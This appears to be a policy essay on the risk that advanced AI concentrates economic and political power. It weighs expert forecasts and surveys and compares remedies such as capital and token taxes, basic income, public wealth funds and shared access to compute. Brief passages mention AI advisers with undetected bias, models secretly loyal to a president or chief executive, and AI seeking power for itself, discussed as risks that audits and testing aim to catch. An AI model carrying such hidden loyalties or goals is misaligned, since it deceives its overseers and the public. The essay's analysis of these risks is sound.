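The numbers deserve little weight. nonplus describes them as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model, but the model's inputs are gut estimates too. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses lets readers see where they disagree, but it adds no data. It can also make the answer very sensitive to small changes in those guesses. If a route has three steps and each has a 60% chance, the total is 22%. At 50% each it is 13%, and at 70% it is 34%. Hardly anyone can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance for an unprecedented event.

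Other guesses vary widely. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, gives a probability of more than 50% to stable autocracy as the default outcome, though its author expects parts of the argument to be wrong. Stable autocracy is a broader outcome than rule by fewer than 25 people, so the two figures don't contradict each other. People who publish such estimates are also probably more worried than those who never make one.

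### Presidents or chief executives?

The right policy depends heavily on whether company leaders or heads of state are the bigger danger. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries that police and armies may come to depend on AI from one leading company, whose systems might obey its chief executive instead of the government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers a government to lead the first project to build human-level AI. Company boards were not designed to govern political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it.

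If nonplus is right, handing the project to a government could reduce the smaller risk but increase the larger one. Hadshar similarly argues that oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials. The most important factor is probably whether the body in charge has to answer to anyone else.

### What 272 experts said

The largest recent study of expert opinion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers a much shorter period. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their ratings. They held three rounds in late 2025.

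The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Power centralisation ranked fourth, behind dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, and just ahead of false information. If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical safeguards, only five stayed above 10%, including power centralisation and "inequality & unemployment".

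A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Seven technology companies lost $800 billion in market value on one day in July 2026, so an expert who expected a costly wave of unemployment could have chosen "catastrophic" without expecting a permanent elite. An expert thinking of permanent dictatorship would have chosen the same category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move a risk across the 10% line.

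The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with safeguards. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 71%. The risks overlap, so the experts' estimates imply a lower chance than that, but they still suggest that the threshold for a catastrophe was low, the panel was very pessimistic, or people struggle to assign small probabilities to frightening events.

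The ranking is more useful than the percentages. It shows that concern about concentrated power extends beyond a few researchers at Forethought, and that the experts still placed it near the top after reading each other's reasons.

### Wider surveys of researchers and the public

Larger surveys show widespread worry about inequality, but they measure concern rather than probability. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. About 71% said that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control people.

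The same survey shows how much wording matters. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating all human occupations by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the wording of the questions probably explains most of that 69-year gap.

A 2025 Pew Research Center report compared surveys of American AI experts and the public, both now old by the standards of this field. About three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with about a quarter of the public. Roughly two-thirds of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with two-fifths of the experts. Neither question was directly about inequality, but the answers suggest that people who work on AI expect to be among the winners and most others don't. The public may know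 more about its own jobs, and the experts more about AI.

### Why power might stay spread out

Power is fairly dispersed now. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no country earns more than about a quarter of world income. Several things could keep it that way.

AI may not speed up AI research very much. Research needs chips for experiments as well as ideas, so adding millions of AI researchers might soon bring little extra progress. Cotra points out that the leading laboratories have been within months of each other for the last couple of years, but that a few months can become a much bigger lead if progress accelerates. If AI's abilities double every year, a company that is three months ahead has AI 1.2 times as good as its rival's, but if they double every month, its AI is eight times as good. But the rival speeds up too, and may catch up if the leader runs into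 a limit.

Another reason is that powerful people have a lot to lose. A billionaire, a senator or a general has little reason to help someone else become all-powerful, and even the AI industry spent money on opposite sides in the 2026 elections. But rivals have to notice the danger in time, and some may prefer to join the likely winner. Such an alliance is one of nonplus's two largest routes to control by a few. 80,000 Hours adds that plotters may hesitate to use AI that seems unreliable, because it could turn on them.

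In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. The last step is slow because organisations have to change how they work and are careful where mistakes are dangerous.

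This argument is about adoption, so the rapid progress of AI since then doesn't refute it. Most firms still use AI lightly, and its effect on productivity is hard to see. Moll and Imas also show that someone can expect an explosion in AI's abilities but fairly slow economic change. But slow adoption by everyone else wouldn't necessarily hold back a small group with the best AI. At Anthropic, agents already work several hours for each hour that an employee works. If hospitals and courts take 20 years to adopt AI and one laboratory or ministry takes two, the delay could widen the gap in power.

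### Could some concentration make the world safer?

One argument for concentration is that spreading AI widely has dangers too. A single developer would have no rivals to race against, so it could take more time over safety. A single dominant country would have no equal to fight. If only one group had AI that could help design biological weapons, fewer people could misuse it. Cotra accepts part of this argument. She considers keeping several companies at the same level so that none becomes too powerful, but notes that this would be hard to arrange and that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe.

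Hadshar replies that these risks can be reduced without a benevolent dictatorship. Governments can regulate developers and negotiate with each other, and checking AI for hidden goals helps against both human plotters and AI that seeks power for itself. She adds that getting to a world with one dominant power could be more dangerous than living in one, because if everyone believes the winner will take everything, they have more reason to cut corners or attack first. She finds the overall effect on other risks unclear.

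Even if concentrating power made the world safer, much would depend on who ended up in charge. People willing to seize power may be unusually ruthless, and those who begin with good intentions would face no consequences for abandoning them. *The value of moral diversity* adds that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. Having many value systems has drawbacks, but it lets groups trade over what each cares about most and probably improves moral thinking.

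A secure ruler might treat people well, since AI could produce enough to make everyone rich and the ruler would have less need to repress opponents. But people would have no remedy if the ruler stopped treating them well. Death has limited how long past dictators ruled, but a government run by AI could keep pursuing a dead ruler's goals indefinitely.

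## Proposals to spread income, access and control

A proposal that spreads income, access or control may do nothing for the other two. A generous monthly payment would let people live without wages but give them no say over the AI that funds it. Giving everyone free use of a frontier model wouldn't stop its owners from collecting most of the profit. Economists have at least modelled the proposals for spreading income, while those for access and control are supported mostly by argument.

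### Taxing capital, wherever it goes

Trammell and Patel think that under full automation, a high, progressive, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing without limit. Progressive rates would offset the higher returns and savings of the rich. Trammell and Patel would also tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones. People seem to care less about their heirs' money than their own, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

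Any tax on capital would cost more growth than it does today. Growth now comes mainly from better technology, but if machines could build more machines without human help, it would depend on how much owners reinvested. If capital earns a return $r$, the tax rate is $\tau$, owners reinvest a fraction $s$ of what is left and everyone else spends what they get, the economy grows at

$$g = s(1-\tau)r$$

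If capital returns 30% a year and its owners reinvest 80% of their after-tax income, the economy grows 24% a year without a tax and 12% with a 50% tax. After ten years, the untaxed economy is 8.6 times its original size and the taxed one 3.1 times. People without capital are still better off with the tax, because they receive half the income of the smaller economy and would receive nothing without it. The loss of growth would be smaller if they saved some of what they receive.

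Owners can also move their capital abroad. They can't easily ship a factory, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new money in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the capital after around a decade. At 100% a year, this takes one year. Robots also wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, so owners could put them almost anywhere.

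Countries therefore have a reason to undercut each other's tax rates. Suppose two countries each host machines that earn $100 billion a year, taxed at 40%, so each collects $40 billion. If one cuts its rate to 30% and attracts half of the other's machines, it collects $45 billion and the other only $20 billion. Some coordination is possible. About 140 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from the tax's main rules. Sanctions might not work against a tax haven with many robots, because its economy could soon outgrow those of the countries imposing them.

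Owners can't move land to escape a tax. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income. If the share were the same in the United States, even a tax that took all of that income would raise about $5,900 a year per adult.

Governments can also tax what people spend, and such a tax doesn't depend on where the machines are. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour this while AI is replacing workers but humans still account for most consumption. If AI systems later used a large share of resources themselves, for example to build more chips, human spending would be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to a harvest, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

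Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so a simple consumption tax takes a larger share of their income. It also leaves fortunes untaxed until their owners spend them, and Trammell and Patel warn that the rich may put off spending until a government lowers the rate.

### Taxing the use of AI

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on the tokens customers buy, which AI companies would pay to the government of the customer's country. At 10%, a country where a million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot would collect $24 million a year, even if it had no AI company or data centre. Poorer countries could therefore get some revenue from AI companies whose profits they can't tax.

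An AI company might report fewer tokens than it sold to lower its tax. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the count, that the company pay a standard amount per model if the check fails, and that auditors get access to the model's workings as a last resort. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two reliably. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own chips could avoid the tax entirely unless governments tracked chips. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups.

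Another problem is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy to produce other goods or services, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced a thousand clerks with AI agents might then pay no token tax on them, while a student would pay it on a homework helper. If the tax is meant to make up for lost taxes on wages, it would not apply to much of the automation that causes the loss.

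Governments could instead tax the number of computing operations, which is easier to measure. But if a company produced the same answers with half the operations, it would pay half the tax while replacing just as much human work.

### Equal payments or equal shares?

A universal basic income gives everyone the same regular payment without conditions. According to Growiec and colleagues, people in trials have generally worked about as much as before and felt better and more secure, but no country has adopted such a scheme permanently. Most trials use outside money to pay a limited number of people for a few years, so they don't test the taxes a national scheme would need or what people would do in a country without jobs.

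The effect of equal payments on inequality depends heavily on who pays for them. In the ten-person economy after automation, the owner gets 120 of a total income of 200, and the Gini coefficient is 0.5. The government could raise 60 in tax and give each person 6. If it taxes only the owner, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.23. If it takes 30% of everyone's income, the coefficient falls only to 0.35, because workers pay for part of their own benefit.

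A payment also has to grow with the economy. If it starts at 10% of national income and the amount stays fixed while the economy grows by 10% a year, it will be worth less than 4% of national income after ten years. Owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for keeping the amount fixed.

Universal basic capital would give everyone an equal claim on the income from companies or machines. Growiec and colleagues describe a version in which large firms would give some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to citizens. Each firm's contribution would depend on its sales in the country, so it couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters abroad. Payments would rise automatically with profits, and both wealth and income would become more equal.

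Plans to give people shares would need to ban selling them, or ownership could soon become concentrated again. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply. But someone who can't sell a share also can't use it to start a business or pay for an emergency, and has less control over it than an ordinary shareholder.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that redistributing income isn't enough, because differences in wealth still produce differences in power. They propose turning leading AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or putting AI development under national or international ownership. They also prefer a guaranteed job to a basic income, because a payment could leave people without a purpose. There would be useful work to do, since markets undervalue work such as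 mental health support and environmental restoration. But people might not find a job meaningful if they knew that a machine could do it better.

### The best policy depends on what AI becomes

Growiec and colleagues use their model to compare these policies at three stages. The table assumes that the government pays out the revenue from each tax equally.

| Policy | AI as a tool | Partial automation | Full automation |
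|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Reduces inequality | Reduces inequality | Among the most effective |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Reduces inequality | Reduces inequality | Among the most effective |
| Consumption tax | Smaller effect | Smaller effect, but useful for revenue | Smaller effect, and may fail |
| Land or energy tax | Smaller effect | Smaller effect | Smaller effect |
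| Token tax | Useful at first | Useful for a time | Almost no lasting effect |

If AI remains a tool, inequality rises at first but falls back towards its old level, so a temporary tax on AI might be enough. At first, this tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax would, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general.

Partial automation ends much the same way, but the rise in inequality may last longer. People who do the remaining human tasks earn a lot, while those whose work AI can do earn no more than the AI costs. Supporting the second group therefore matters more at this stage.

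With full automation, income goes to the owners of hardware, so giving everyone shares or taxing capital would still spread it. A tax on AI tokens would raise little, because software would earn almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues prefer shares to taxes because shares would give owners less reason to hide income or move it abroad.

The model probably understates what a token tax could do. Customers' token bills also pay for chips and electricity, so taxing them would partly tax the scarce hardware. A laboratory with a monopoly could also keep charging high prices for its software. Because the model doesn't resolve the question of market power or estimate magnitudes, it is more useful for identifying which taxes might stop working than for setting a rate.

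### What a public fund would have to earn

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest current American proposal in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

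To pay $D$ a year to each of $N$ adults without shrinking, a fund worth $F$ needs a yearly return, after inflation, of

$$r = \frac{D \times N}{F}$$

The United States has about 270 million adults and a yearly national income of roughly $32 trillion. Paying each adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, or about a tenth of national income. The table shows the return that funds of different sizes would need to cover that cost.

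| Size of fund | Share of yearly national income | Return needed for $1,000 per adult | Return needed for $12,000 per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | 22% | 3.9% | 46% |
| $32 trillion | 100% | 0.8% | 10% |
| $64 trillion | 200% | 0.4% | 5% |
| $96 trillion | 300% | 0.3% | 3.4% |

Shares have historically returned about 5% to 7% a year after inflation. A fund the size of Sanders's could pay a useful bonus, but to replace even a low wage, a fund would need assets worth about two years' national income. Norway's fund is larger than that relative to its economy, but it took decades of oil money to build.

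A public fund that owned shares only in AI companies would give the public more if those companies became much more valuable, which is also when workers would be most likely to need the money. In that respect, the fund would work like insurance. But the gains from AI might go to chip makers or to companies that use AI, so a fund that owned a broad range of assets would be safer.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the broader economy and pay returns to every citizen. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's paper leaves the financing for policymakers and AI companies to work out. OpenAI has also reportedly offered the US government a 1% to 5% stake in itself (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). The company was worth about $850 billion in June, so a 5% stake that paid out 5% of its value each year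 would give each adult about $8 a year. Substantial payments would require many other companies to contribute.

President Trump said that month that he was open to public stakes in AI companies, although no legal mechanism for them existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government that owns part of a company loses money when it fines that company or helps a rival.

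Critics of the Sanders bill say it would push AI companies abroad, as The Center Square reports. The tax might not affect investments already made, but Newsday (2026) explains that new companies would also have to pay it once they reached the threshold. An investor in a start-up would therefore expect to lose half the company just as it began to succeed, and a founder might stop at $199 million in sales or move to Canada.

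The bill's two aims also conflict. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay citizens. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, which would reduce the public's votes.

### Sharing access without sharing weapons

A government could offer AI as a public service, as it does with libraries. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with documented training data and methods. Public services can support languages with few speakers and people whom companies have little reason to serve. But a model that a government can afford to train will probably be less capable than the best models. The Kenyan experiment also suggests that an AI adviser can help stronger users more even when everyone has equal access to it. User training and human support might matter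 as much as the model.

Everyone could instead get an allotment of compute. In 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a "universal basic compute", a share of a future model's computing that each person could use, sell or donate. At the $1 an hour assumed earlier for an agent, an hour a day for every American adult would cost about $99 billion a year, or 0.3% of national income. That hour would help a lot with claiming a tax refund, but not much with competing for a flat against an investor who can buy a thousand times as much compute. If people could sell their allotments, those who needed money most would probably sell first.

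Growiec and colleagues describe "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Countries would cap the production of chips and robots, sell permits to companies and pay the revenue to citizens. Because companies would have to pay before building anything, the charge would be harder to evade. But the permits would spread income rather than access, and the highest bidders would still own the machines.

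A cheap agent is of little use if banks and shops accept only their own agents. Common standards would make it possible for other agents to connect. Anthropic published a standard for connecting AI to other software in 2024, and many of its competitors adopted it. But a shop can still refuse a connection that a standard makes possible. A law could require large platforms to accept any agent that a customer has authorised, as Britain's open banking rules do for payment apps. Platforms would reasonably object that some agents are insecure or easy to fool, so they would need a way to exclude dangerous agents without excluding competitors.

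Releasing a model's weights gives people access that no company can withdraw, which is dangerous if the model can help them cause serious harm. Suppose 100 million people can use a model that gives real help with biological weapons, and one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to build such a weapon. If the model runs only on its maker's servers and safeguards stop 95% of those people, five can still get help. If they can download the model and remove its safeguards, all 100 can. Releasing the weights of a model that only helps people write better emails does almost no harm.

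80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI capabilities widely when that is safe, and with several trusted bodies when it isn't. This seems sensible, but somebody has to decide what is safe to share. A laboratory could use safety as an excuse to protect its lead, and a government could use it to keep the best AI for itself.

### Putting more than one group in control

80,000 Hours has Congress and independent auditors in mind, among others, for access to frontier models. In the Apex story, officials couldn't detect the bias in their AI advisers because they had only weaker models to check them with. With their own frontier models, a legislature could test a minister's forecasts and a court could test claims about whether a supplier was dangerous. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 for a similar reason, partly to avoid depending on the president's figures. Wider access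 would increase the risk of theft, since each additional organisation is another target for spies. It would also help little if the ruling party controls the legislature and doesn't want to check the government's claims.

Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one company to cut off a government or steer its decisions. If three suppliers each have an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But their failures may not be independent. Three American companies could all stop on an order from Washington, and models trained on similar data may share a bias. Having several suppliers also may not protect citizens from their own government. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it let the government replace the company that had refused to support mass surveillance.

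Transparency would help outsiders notice an attempt to take control. 80,000 Hours wants developers to disclose what their AI can do, how they use it and what rules they train it to follow, and to protect employees who report abuses. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require some of this. However, publishing the rules can't reveal a loyalty that someone has hidden in the model. Auditors would have to test for that, and developers would need enough security to stop a few insiders from tampering with training. Nobody knows how well such tests would work against a developer with much better AI than the auditors have.

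AI could also check a leader's power if it followed the law rather than the leader. Developers would train military and government systems to refuse illegal orders, such as an order to arrest opposition legislators, and have testers try to trick the systems into helping with a coup. This would restore a check that is lost when machines replace soldiers who might disobey.

The rule is hard to write because a leader who controls the legislature can make repression legal, and one who controls the courts can have the law interpreted in their favour. A system that refuses orders too readily could also fail in a real emergency. Requiring two independent offices to approve certain orders, or any change to the system's training, would partly address these problems, but not if the same person appoints both. The rules would also need to come from a legislature, since the Pentagon has rejected restrictions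 set by a supplier.

### Acting while citizens still have leverage

Most of these remedies need political support, which will be harder to get if citizens lose their leverage. Irwin and colleagues want token taxes to become law before that happens. But to address the objection that the tax would slow innovation, they suggest phasing it in only once AI profits reach "transformative levels". A legislature could do both by passing a tax now that starts automatically later, for example when labour's share of income falls below 40%. But a later government could repeal the tax before anyone had received enough money from it to want to defend it.

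The owners' promises in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the vote had the same weakness. By this reasoning, giving people shares now is better than promising them an income later, though a government that controls a robotic army could still take the shares back.

Acting early also has drawbacks. If AI remains a tool, the model by Growiec and colleagues implies that much of the extra inequality will go away without permanent redistribution, and a heavy tax could delay useful products unnecessarily. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier under full automation as long as democracy lasts, because the government would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. So the case for acting early depends mainly on how likely democracy is to survive automation.

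Trammell and Patel argue that the ability to destroy things also gives people power, and that AI may spread this ability, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They are fairly hopeful that a society could, with some imagination, keep enough power in many hands to give people a say without letting anyone cause a catastrophe. They don't explain how, and the limits on access that would prevent misuse would also take away this source of power.

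### When the remedy strengthens the government

A government strong enough to tax and police AI companies may itself become a danger. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so two branches of government would have to agree. But a president whose party controlled Congress could gain influence over every leading AI company at once. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to run AI policy at the White House, warns that government ownership would speed up the merging of state and corporate power and could lead to a system of social surveillance, according to 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site.

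The danger doesn't depend on Sacks's motives, though he does have an interest in keeping AI companies private. An alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company was one of the two largest routes in the 23% estimate. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier agrees with Sanders that concentrated power is the most urgent risk from AI but disagrees with his plan for addressing it.

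A fund could limit government control by holding non-voting shares, or by putting shares in personal accounts that officials can't freeze. Citizens would then get the income without the government controlling the companies, but they would gain no control themselves. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so it doesn't own the companies that the government regulates. An American AI fund could hardly do the same, because most leading AI companies are American.

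Oversight of companies can also help officials seize power, so 80,000 Hours favours measures that are hard to misuse, such as transparency and checks for hidden goals in AI models. An audit can expose a model that is secretly loyal to a president or a chief executive, provided neither chooses the auditor.
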